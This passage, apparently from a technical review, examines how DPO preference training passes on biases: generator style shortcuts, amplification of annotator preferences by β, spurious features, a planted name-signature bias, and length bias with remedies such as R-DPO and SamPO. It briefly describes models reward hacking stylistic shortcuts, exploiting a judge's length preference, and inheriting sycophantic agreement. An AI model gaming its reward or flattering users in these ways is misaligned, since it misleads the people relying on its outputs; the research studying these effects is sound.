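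| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

Length is the most visible difference between the generators, but it doesn't explain the poor results. The two Qwen datasets have a strong length bias and did slightly better than the OLMo 2 datasets, which have almost none.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked at style, recording 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These included bold text, bullet points and a row of hash signs before the final answer. A logistic regression using only these features separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. Neither figure describes a typical dataset, because maths answers have unusually rigid formats and the second pair was picked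 to show how extreme the problem can be.

Some of these markers may also be signs of quality. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker the task required would appear in both responses and so predict nothing. But a small model may omit a required marker, and then its absence is a real mistake.

The training curves support this. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher. Averaged over models and settings, it was about 27% higher in the single-pair runs than in runs on the other kind of data. The single-pair models thus learned to predict the labels very well without improving on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking because, they argue, the prompts and the difference in quality were the same in both settings. The prompts were the same, but the differences in quality may not have been, because the responses came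 from different models. The answers of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one may also be easy to tell apart by their quality.

A direct test would be to remove the stylistic differences and train again. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical for such a varied dataset, so they increased the number of generators instead. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and, rather than use a judge, took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks for four other models.

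| Model trained | Original data with judge | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

More generators helped three of the four models, though none came close to the judged data. Much of the gain came from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points on it, but its average over the other six tests fell. Besides being more diverse, the new datasets use different models from the single pairs and rank them by benchmark scores, including IFEval scores. The results therefore fit the idea that single pairs teach shortcuts, but they don't isolate that effect. Single pairs also did not always perform poorly. Mistral 7B gained 0.80 points from the Gemma pair, more than from the judged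 data.

### Why other developers had better results

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a model from the OLMo 2 family. The average score of the seven-billion-parameter SFT version rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with their Qwen 2.5 pairs, and to 54.8 with its original preference data. Differences in the benchmarks explain only part of the contrast. The Tülu model's largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues did not use, but it still gained over four points on average across the other benchmarks.

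The models that generate the responses may matter more. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen data, the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777. They suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded every response cut off at the limit, which also removed any such repetition. A model can learn to avoid these loops, which is useful, without learning to prefer longer answers.

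How strong both responses are relative to the trained model may also matter. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The benefit grew as the difference in quality rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Only the pairings of the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse. During those two runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues think this does more harm when both responses are much better than the trained model's own answers, because training then suppresses good behaviour. The Gemma 27B and 9B pair could have the same effect on a 1B model. Nobody has yet trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs, which would show whether the generators or the trained model made the difference.

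*Olmo 3* used the size rule successfully, preferring responses from Qwen3 32B to those from Qwen3 0.6B, but combined these pairs with others that a GPT model had judged. This made its dataset more varied than any of the single-pair datasets. The paper also reports the bias that the formula predicts, since larger models write longer responses and models trained on the pairs became much wordier. The developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

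Geng and Lambert (2026) describe the final preference mixture for Olmo 3 in *Research in the Wild*, a talk about bringing delta learning into the model. They included weak models in the pool that the judge scored, used the worst response as the rejected one, and added the size-based pairs. One problem they met was that models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Traits like a false name can pass from a generator to the trained model without any annotator preferring them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* makes a similar claim about agreement with the user, and its experiments include pairs in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

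### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones, even though DPO learns from the difference between them. Performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses instead. Better chosen responses also helped when the difference in quality stayed the same.

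They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l that of rejected ones, and suppose the two are drawn independently for each prompt. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

The formula holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also shows why the rejected responses can matter less. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in texts that the generator of the chosen responses almost never writes, they give similar ratios for the texts it does write.

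For a spurious feature, however, the rejected responses matter as much as the chosen ones. Suppose the generator of the chosen responses uses lists in 80% of its answers, the generator of the rejected responses uses them in 30%, and the two differ in nothing else. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 0.8/0.3 for answers with lists and 0.2/0.7 for answers without them. With β = 1, the best policy's odds of using a list are about 9.3 times those of the reference policy, and a smaller β makes this factor larger. If the rejected responses also used lists 80% of the time, the factor would be 1. Geng and colleagues' bold-section test showed the same pattern when both responses had three sections.

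Pan and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a policy to become much better than its chosen responses, but Geng and colleagues found that it can. DPO on UltraFeedback pairs from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B raised that model's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. In their Tülu experiments, better chosen responses helped until they matched the level of the model in training, and made little difference beyond that. The two groups agree that very weak chosen responses limit the gain, but disagree about how much a policy gains from chosen responses above its own level.

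### Pairs unlike the model's own output

Offline pairs may also leave out responses that the policy would produce. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) analyses a single training step, which makes a response more probable if it wins more often in the data than the current implicit reward predicts, and less probable if it wins less often. If a response never appears in the data, the step leaves its probability unchanged. Training therefore does not correct bad habits or directly reinforce good answers that are missing from the pairs.

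But the policy uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one pair can also change the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. The 81 bold sections are a more extreme example, since no training response contained anywhere near that many. A dataset can therefore push the policy's own answers toward a generator's style even when it fails to teach the policy about those answers.

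Kim and colleagues recommend generating new pairs after each update so that the data reflect the current policy. The effect on generator bias depends on who writes the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes only the rejected ones, training amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. The policy then copies their style along with their quality. If the policy writes both responses, the identity of the generator can no longer predict the label, but features the judge favors still can, as in the iterative DPO runs of Zhang and colleagues.

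## How a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the policy

An attribute can predict the label because annotators like it, or because the model that wrote the chosen responses uses it more often. In both cases, DPO training makes the attribute more probable. The size of the increase depends on β and on how often responses with the attribute are chosen.

### A 60% preference at the optimum

Take two responses to one prompt that differ only in that one has a heading, and suppose annotators choose the one with the heading 60% of the time. Let m be its log-ratio (policy over reference) minus the log-ratio of the response without a heading. When the heading wins, the pair's margin is m and its loss is −log σ(βm). When it loses, the margin is −m and the loss is −log σ(−βm). Over many labels the average loss is

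−0.6 · log σ(βm) − 0.4 · log σ(−βm)

Its derivative with respect to βm is σ(βm) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 0.6. At that point βm equals the log-odds of the labels, log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.405, and m is 0.405/β. Since m measures how far the policy has moved the log-odds between the two responses,

policy's odds of the heading = reference's odds of the heading × 1.5^(1/β)

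For any other win rate p, the factor 1.5 becomes p/(1 − p). The table shows how often the policy uses the attribute, counting only these two responses.

| Annotators choose the attribute | Reference policy uses it | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 55% | 50% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
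| 60% | 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 10% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |

The trained model still predicts the labels correctly. Its implicit rewards for the two responses differ by 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% preference whatever β is. But the policy samples answers from its own probabilities, without scaling by β, so its log-odds between the two responses differ from the reference policy's by 0.405/β, which is 4.05 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, the trained policy uses the attribute as often as annotators choose it only when β is 1.

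It takes roughly 10,000 labels to distinguish a 51% preference from an even split. Yet at β = 0.1, a preference that small raises the probability of the preferred response to about 60% when the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, that there are enough labels for the observed share to match the annotators' true one, and that the network can change this one choice without affecting others. It also assumes that the responses differ in no other way. If their quality differs, the quality gap is added to the bias, and the sum is divided by β. Suppose annotators favour a heading by 0.405, but the response without one is better by 0.6. At β = 0.1, the odds of the response with the heading then fall by a factor of about 7.

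That choice is rare, however, because a policy can usually put a heading on the better answer too. Ferrara and colleagues state that in this case, if the implicit reward takes on a bias of size c toward an attribute, the policy's odds of writing an answer with the attribute rather than the same answer without it grow by a factor of e^(c/β).

### Mean differences and correlation with quality

The responses in a real preference pair differ in many ways at once. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed which features DPO learns from such pairs. It used a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Some features make up the response's real quality and the rest are spurious. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, a change in its weight equals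 the change in the policy's log-odds of producing a response with that feature, other things being equal.

With such a policy, DPO becomes a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the differences between the features of the two responses. Let μ be the average difference (chosen minus rejected) for each feature, and Σ the matrix of average products of every two differences. While β times the margin is small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, and the weights θ at the optimum satisfy

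Σ · (θ − θ_ref) = (2/β) · μ

In the heading example, the difference is +1 in 60% of the labels and −1 in 40%, so μ is 0.2 and Σ is 1. The approximate weight change is then 0.4/β, very close to the exact 0.405/β.

Now take two features, quality and lists, and suppose that in every pair exactly one response is better and exactly one has a list. Let μ_q and μ_s be their average differences, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. It is 1 if the better response always has the list and 0 if lists and quality are unrelated. Solving the equation gives

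change in the weight on lists = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρ · μ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms in the general version of this formula. The first is mean bias. If the chosen responses have the spurious feature more often than the rejected ones, μ_s is positive and the feature's weight grows, even if the feature has nothing to do with quality. The second, which they call correlation leakage, works through ρ. If a spurious feature is correlated with quality, some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to the feature, even when μ_s is zero. They prove that the feature's weight is nonzero whenever μ_s or ρ is nonzero, except in special cases where the two terms cancel.

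One of those special cases is the model that DPO itself assumes. Suppose the better response has the list in 80% of pairs, and annotators ignore lists and pick the better response 60% of the time. Lists then win 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), so an audit would show a preference for them. Here μ_q is 0.2, μ_s is 0.12 and ρ is 0.6. The numerator is 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, so the optimal policy uses lists no more than the reference does. The same cancellation happens whenever the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone and the policy can represent that quality, because the regression then gives the spurious feature zero weight.

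Correlation can still bias the policy before training reaches the optimum. At the start, the weights move in proportion to μ, so in this example the weight on lists grows 60% as fast as the weight on quality. It rises to almost a quarter of quality's final weight before returning to zero, so a run that stops early keeps some weight on lists.

Correlation also does harm when the model cannot detect differences in quality. A small model may be unable to distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one but can easily detect which has a list. In the example, it would then learn only from the 56% win rate. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would increase its use of lists from 50% to 92% of the time, although no annotator cared about lists.

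### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

μ and Σ are averages over the distribution that the pairs come from. Collecting more pairs from that distribution doesn't change these averages, so it doesn't change the optimal weight on the spurious feature.

Moya and colleagues express this by splitting the trained model's performance loss in use into an estimation error and a shift error. The estimation error comes from having a limited number of pairs and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. The shift error comes from the difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use, so collecting more data from the training distribution doesn't reduce it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies the same reasoning and changes the training pairs instead of collecting more of them.

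The shift error depends on the weight on the spurious feature multiplied by the change in how strongly the feature predicts the label. If lists keep winning as often as they did in training, the error is zero, however much the model relies on them. This doesn't show that the reliance is harmless, because the error only measures how well the model ranks pairs of responses. It would also be zero for a policy that signs nearly all its answers with names from one group, as long as annotators kept favouring those names.

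Three experiments support the analysis. In the first, a simulation with five quality features and five spurious ones, the estimation error fell as the dataset grew, while the shift error levelled off. The second used a small neural network that received the features only in scrambled form. When Moya and colleagues reversed the link between the spurious features and quality, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, far worse than guessing, and more training data did not improve this.

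The third experiment trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with quality in the training data. The model was right 92% of the time on test pairs similar to the training data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. It had therefore learned much about real quality but still relied on the irrelevant details. All three experiments used synthetic data, so Moya and colleagues could control exactly which features mattered.

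### Planting a known bias

The hotel test measures choices, not what a model writes. Testing a model's writing for bias requires a dataset with a known bias and a policy that can reproduce that bias in its own answers. Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and contains responses with a marker of gender or race, so they built one, Signed-UltraFeedback.

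They took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and added signatures to most of the responses. The 89 first names came from published lists used in research on discrimination, and each name suggests both a gender (woman or man) and a race (black or white). The pairs were of three kinds:

| What differs in the pair | Number of pairs | How Ferrara and colleagues made them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 2,887 | Two real responses, unsigned or signed with the same name |
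| Only the name | 1,462 | One response copied and signed with two names that differ in gender or in race |
| Answer and name | 2,828 | Two real responses signed with names from different groups |

Sixty simulated annotators then labelled the pairs, giving each pair four judgments. An annotator preferred one response to another with probability σ(quality gap + bias), where the quality gap was half the difference between the two responses' GPT-4 scores. Each annotator had separate biases for gender and race. On average, these favoured women's names and black-coded names by about 1 in log-odds, roughly as strongly as the real annotators in MultiPref favoured longer answers. When two responses differed only in the name, annotators chose the one with the woman's name 72% of the time (a log-odds of 0.95) and the one with the black-coded name 67% of the time (0.70). The race effect was weaker because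 a third of the annotators had a slight bias against black-coded names.

Before DPO, Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the winning answers, signed with random names, so that the reference policy would have almost no preference among the names. They then ran DPO for 1,000 steps with β = 0.1. To measure the result, they gave each model 300 new prompts that asked for a signed answer and computed the probability of each of the 89 names at the start of the signature. The last two columns compare the measured change in log-odds with the formula's prediction, which is the labels' log-odds divided by β.

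| Model and type of name | Reference | After DPO | Measured shift | Shift at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, woman | 0.498 | 0.964 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, black | 0.517 | 0.991 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, woman | 0.465 | 0.967 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, black | 0.521 | 0.986 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, woman | 0.466 | 0.988 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B, black | 0.503 | 0.995 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

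In three models from different families, a preference of around 70% in the labels became a near-certainty in the policy. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the shift and strong amplification, but it overestimates the size. At the exact optimum, all these rates would be above 99.9%, whereas the measured shifts are between a third and three quarters of the predicted ones.

In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum, so a figure like 0.96 reflects how far the training went as well as what the labels contained. Ferrara and colleagues showed this in another test, where they trained the 0.5B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With the same labels, β and number of steps, a learning rate four times as high raised the final probability of a woman's name from 0.952 to 0.996, and the shift in log-odds grew from 3.0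 to 5.5.

The formula also predicts the wrong order for the two attributes. The labels favoured women's names more strongly than black-coded names, but in all three models the shift was larger for race. The way models split names into tokens may explain this, though nobody has tested it directly. For Qwen, nearly every white-coded name is a single token, while most black-coded names take two or three. Many black-coded names share a first fragment such as "La" or "De", so an update that makes one of these fragments more probable raises the probability of many of the names at once.

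Shared fragments also distort the names that appear in generated text. The 0.5B reference policy gave black-coded names a probability of 0.517, but with ordinary sampling settings 79% of its signatures were black-coded. These settings discard unlikely tokens, which removes many separate white-coded names but keeps the common fragments. After DPO, practically every sampled signature was the name of a black woman, and three names made up 87% of them. Ferrara and colleagues rely on the probabilities because a count of sampled signatures would mix the effect of DPO with that of the sampling.

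### From simulated to real annotators

Because the researchers planted the bias and balanced the reference policy, they can attribute the shift to the preference labels. This attribution would be less certain with any dataset of real judgments. But the simulation does not show whether human annotators favour such names, and Ferrara and colleagues stress that it tracks a marker in the text, not prejudice. The simulated annotators also follow exactly the kind of model that the theory assumes, with a fixed bias added to quality. A fifth of the pairs differ only in the name, which makes the bias unusually easy to learn.

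Real labels can give quite different results. The annotators in MultiPref favoured Markdown with a log-odds of 0.98, slightly more than the simulated annotators favoured women's names. With the same β and number of steps, DPO raised the 0.5B model's rate of using Markdown only from 0.583 to 0.618, less than the uncertainty of ±0.053. In the 8B model, the rate rose from 0.560 to 0.567. Both comparisons adjust for answer length. Under the formula, both rates would have exceeded 99.9%.

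Part of the discrepancy must come from the 0.98 itself. MultiPref has no pairs that differ only in formatting, so this raw win rate also reflects length and quality. The difference in tasks also contributes. A prompt that asks for a signature makes the model choose between names within a few tokens, whereas formatting depends on the question and involves many small decisions throughout an answer. The formula can therefore show how strong amplification could become, but it can't predict the policy's bias from a raw win rate in real data.

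### Why only the shared part reaches the policy

Signed-UltraFeedback also shows what happens to differences between annotators. Annotator k has bias θ̄ + ε_k, where θ̄ is the shared bias and the deviations ε_k sum to zero. The shared bias depends only on whether a response has the attribute, so the implicit reward can include it like any other property of the text.

The implicit reward cannot include the annotators' deviations ε_k, because it assigns one number to each prompt and response, whoever is judging. If that number contained ε_k for every annotator k, then all the ε_k would have to be equal for any response with the attribute. Since they add up to zero, each would be zero.

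The votes on black-coded names illustrate the result. The table shows how often the implicit reward of the 0.5B model after DPO correctly predicted new votes on pairs that differed in whether they had a black-coded name. The last column shows how accurately someone who knew each annotator's planted bias could predict such votes.

| Group of 20 annotators | Average bias toward black-coded names | Accuracy of the DPO model | Accuracy with known biases |
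|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 2.62 | 77% | 86% |
| In favour | 1.11 | 65% | 70% |
| Slightly against | −0.34 | 50% | 69% |

For the group that tended to have the opposite preference, the DPO model did no better than chance. It had learned one preference and applied it to everyone. Opposing labels can weaken that preference, but the policy has no way to store who disagreed.

This depends on how annotators are assigned to prompts. In the simulation, each judgment came from an annotator drawn at random. If one group instead labels all the medical questions and another all the coding questions, the subject of a prompt predicts which group judged it. The policy can then learn a different bias for each subject, because the labels on that subject share their group's deviation from the overall average.

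The labels can't show whether the shared part is bias or quality, and standard DPO always treats it as quality. For the log-odds of 0.95 in favour of women's names, at β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of using such a name differ by a factor of about 13,000 between the two assumptions.

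## Length bias, from the labels and from the loss

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers than the models they started from. Researchers have studied this more than any other inherited bias, and they disagree about its cause. Annotators favour longer responses, as the counts from MultiPref show, so the labels alone may explain the bias. But the DPO loss also sums one term per response token, which could make the method itself sensitive to length.

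### Outputs twice as long as the training data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO lengthens answers far more than the small length difference in its training data would suggest. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries that people had compared. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, while the averages for the summaries are 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected responses. This happened at all three values of β tested, and more strongly at the smaller ones.

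Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward to find out how a difference of a few tokens could grow so much. The reward had little or no relation to length on the responses in the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers written by the trained policy. They conclude that DPO exploits its implicit reward outside the training data, much as an RLHF policy exploits a reward model.

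Part of that correlation would appear even in a policy with no preference for length. On a policy's own answers, the average log-ratio equals the KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative and accumulates with each token. In a 0.5B DPO model that Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref, the log-ratio averaged 0.033 per token. At that rate, it is 3.3 for a 100-token answer and 9.9 for a 300-token answer, so longer answers get higher implicit rewards. The doubled outputs are therefore better evidence of a length problem than the correlation is.

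### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, puts a price on length in the RLHF objective. From the reward of each response y they subtract α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is a small positive coefficient. The steps that lead from the RLHF objective to DPO then give the loss

L = −log σ( β · margin + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The new term uses the length difference to account for part of the label before the policy has learned anything. With α = 0.005 and a chosen response 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 1, so at the start of training the loss assigns the observed label a probability of 73% instead of 50%. At β = 0.1, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.050 to 0.027. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.073.

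With α at 0.01 for the dialogues and 0.05 for the summaries, the models' answers were only slightly longer than those of the SFT model. R-DPO also allowed a smaller β without the extra length. R-DPO runs with smaller β produced answers of the same average length as ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their GPT-4-judged win rates were close to 20% better on the dialogues and 15% better on the summaries.

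### Sums over tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the labels favour length but argues that the loss adds to the problem. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a longer response has more terms. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 300, and training has made every token in both about 2% more probable, a log-ratio of 0.02 per token. The table compares DPO with two alternatives that remove the effect of length.

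| Loss | Reward of the 100-token response | Reward of the 300-token response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: sum over all tokens, β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| SamPO: sum over 100 tokens of each, β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Length-normalised DPO: average per token, β = 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under DPO, the implicit reward predicts that the longer response wins 60% of the time, although training has changed the tokens of both equally. Lu and colleagues say that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. In their view, this gives long chosen responses too much influence on training and short, sound ones too little. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO is sensitive to length, based on the derivatives of the loss.

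If every token had instead become 2% less probable, the longer response would have the lower reward, and the probabilities of both responses often fall during DPO. A large margin also reduces a pair's gradient weight. In the example, the weight is 0.040 if the long response is the chosen one and 0.060 if the short one is. Long responses can still have more influence, because each of their 300 tokens contributes to the gradient. But if annotators chose the long and the short response equally often, these contributions would cancel at the start of training. Summing over tokens can make a length preference in the labels easier to learn, but it can't create one from balanced labels.

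DPO sums the log-ratios over tokens because its derivation uses the probability of the whole response. At the exact optimum, the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the labels regardless of the responses' lengths.

### SamPO and its reported gains

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses in each pair. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, then sums the log-ratios of only the sampled tokens for the longer response. The rest of the loss stays the same.

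To test their explanation, they built two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model that averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks.

| Training data | Average after DPO | Average after SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
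| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on the subset with shorter chosen responses damaged the model badly, and SamPO prevented this. This is good evidence that the form of the loss matters when length perfectly predicts the label, but weaker evidence about ordinary data, where the two methods differed by less than a point.

Lu and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO. The 12% figure comes from AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length. On that benchmark, Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate was 23.2% with ordinary DPO and 35.1% with a version of SamPO that also updates the reference policy during training. SamPO without those updates reached 32.0%, and DPO with them reached 25.5%, so the 12-point gain comes from both SamPO and the reference updates.

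In the original experiments, SamPO also shortened most outputs relative to DPO. Tulu 2 13B wrote 262 tokens on average before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. On the Helpful and Harmless prompts, Pythia 2.8B wrote 250 tokens after DPO and 113 after SamPO. But on TL;DR, its summaries were 54 tokens long after DPO and 70 after SamPO.

### The length-normalised loss

A simpler way to remove the sum is to divide each log-ratio by the response's length:

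L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Averages per token are much smaller than sums, so this loss needs a larger β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ordinary β by the median response length over all training pairs. The two losses are then equal for a pair whose responses both have that length. For responses of 250 tokens, a normalised β of 5 corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.02.

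Length-normalised DPO has become common in open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared it with ordinary DPO and SimPO, a method that scores a response by its average log-probability and uses no reference policy. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting model overall, and the developers adopted it. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with β = 5, on the grounds that summed rewards partly reflect length rather than quality. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β for an OLMo 2 model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses it with β = 0.5, because 447 of its 647 pairs differed in style and a model could otherwise have learned to satisfy those preferences through length alone. Curci and colleagues also use it in their single-pair experiments.

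The evidence that length normalisation shortens answers is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes more concise responses and more stable training to it. _A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO_ (2024) compared many training settings and found that the best ones gave shorter answers than DPO. The advantage faded as worse settings were included, and among the top quarter of settings, very long answers were more frequent than under DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to its own method and got significantly lower scores on two chat benchmarks, though it notes that normalising also lowers the effective β.

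A result in *SimPO* (2024) suggests that the loss is not the main cause of long answers. The probabilities DPO models assign to responses correlate more strongly with length than those of SimPO models, yet the DPO models' answers were about as long or slightly shorter. The two methods differ in more than length normalisation, but if summing over tokens were the main reason for long answers, DPO's should have been clearly longer.

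One reason for such results may be that the corrected losses don't fully account for changes in the policy's probability of sampling each response. In the example with 100 and 300 tokens, SamPO and the length-normalised loss both treat the two responses as equally rewarded. But the long response's total log-ratio is 6 and the short one's is 2, so the odds of the policy writing the long one rather than the short one are e⁴, or about 55, times higher than under the reference policy.

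### The test on MultiPref

In September 2026, Ferrara and colleagues compared R-DPO and SamPO on the same human labels, with the same number of training steps and β = 0.1. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on 27,812 judgments from MultiPref and measured the answers to 300 new prompts, cutting off each answer at 512 tokens. Each figure for a trained model in the table is an average over three runs.

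They also report the held-out gap, which is how much better the implicit reward predicts new labels when one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other than when the lengths are closer. A positive gap means the policy has learned the annotators' preference for length.

| Model and method | Average tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Held-out gap | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
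| 0.5B, reference | 289 | – | – | −1.34 |
| 0.5B, DPO | 385 | – | 0.126 | −0.66 |
| 0.5B, R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | −0.74 |
| 0.5B, SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | −0.76 |
| 8B, reference | 310 | – | – | 4.85 |
| 8B, DPO | 378 | – | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| 8B, R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 317 | 89% | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| 8B, SamPO | 383 | −7% | 0.061 | 6.70 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers, 68 to the large model's, and 82 in a repeat with Mistral 7B. These increases are much smaller than the doubling that Park and colleagues saw, though the 512-token limit keeps the averages down.

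R-DPO removed most of the extra length but reversed the bias. Its held-out gap turned negative, meaning that its implicit reward now favored the shorter response in pairs where one was markedly longer. This is probably because the penalty grows in proportion to the difference in tokens, while the annotators' preference for the longer response hardly grows and stays close to a log-odds of 1. With α = 0.005, the penalty matches that preference when the responses differ by about 200 tokens and is twice as large at 400.

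A stronger penalty harmed the 0.5B model. At α = 0.02, a value from earlier work, its answers dropped sharply to 138 tokens, and the judge scored them below the reference policy's. The short answers also used more Markdown. The model's implicit reward predicted the annotators' choice on only 29% of pairs in which one response was markedly longer.

SamPO's results contradict the claim that it reduces verbosity. Its answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's with the small model, and the 5-token difference with the large model was within the noise. SamPO's held-out gap was somewhat smaller than DPO's at both sizes, which suggests that it weakened the link between length and reward without shortening the policy's answers.

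Lu and colleagues trained different models, mostly on labels from GPT-4 rather than from MultiPref's annotators, and SamPO did shorten answers on UltraFeedback. But SamPO is supposed to correct a fault in the loss itself, which should be present whatever the dataset. Its failure on MultiPref and the longer TL;DR summaries show that one can't count on it to shorten answers.

### Length-controlled evaluation

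The judge in the table is a reward model, and its scores for the 8B model rise with answer length. SamPO has the longest answers and the highest score, and the reference policy has the shortest and the lowest. R-DPO's lower score could mean that its answers are worse, or only that they are shorter. Ferrara and colleagues therefore rely on the held-out gap, which doesn't involve the judge.

AlpacaEval's original win rate against a baseline model had the same problem, because a developer could raise it by making a model's answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero, predicts what the judge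 would have chosen, and averages these predictions over all instructions.

Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up, often because their answers were shorter. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes this as consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

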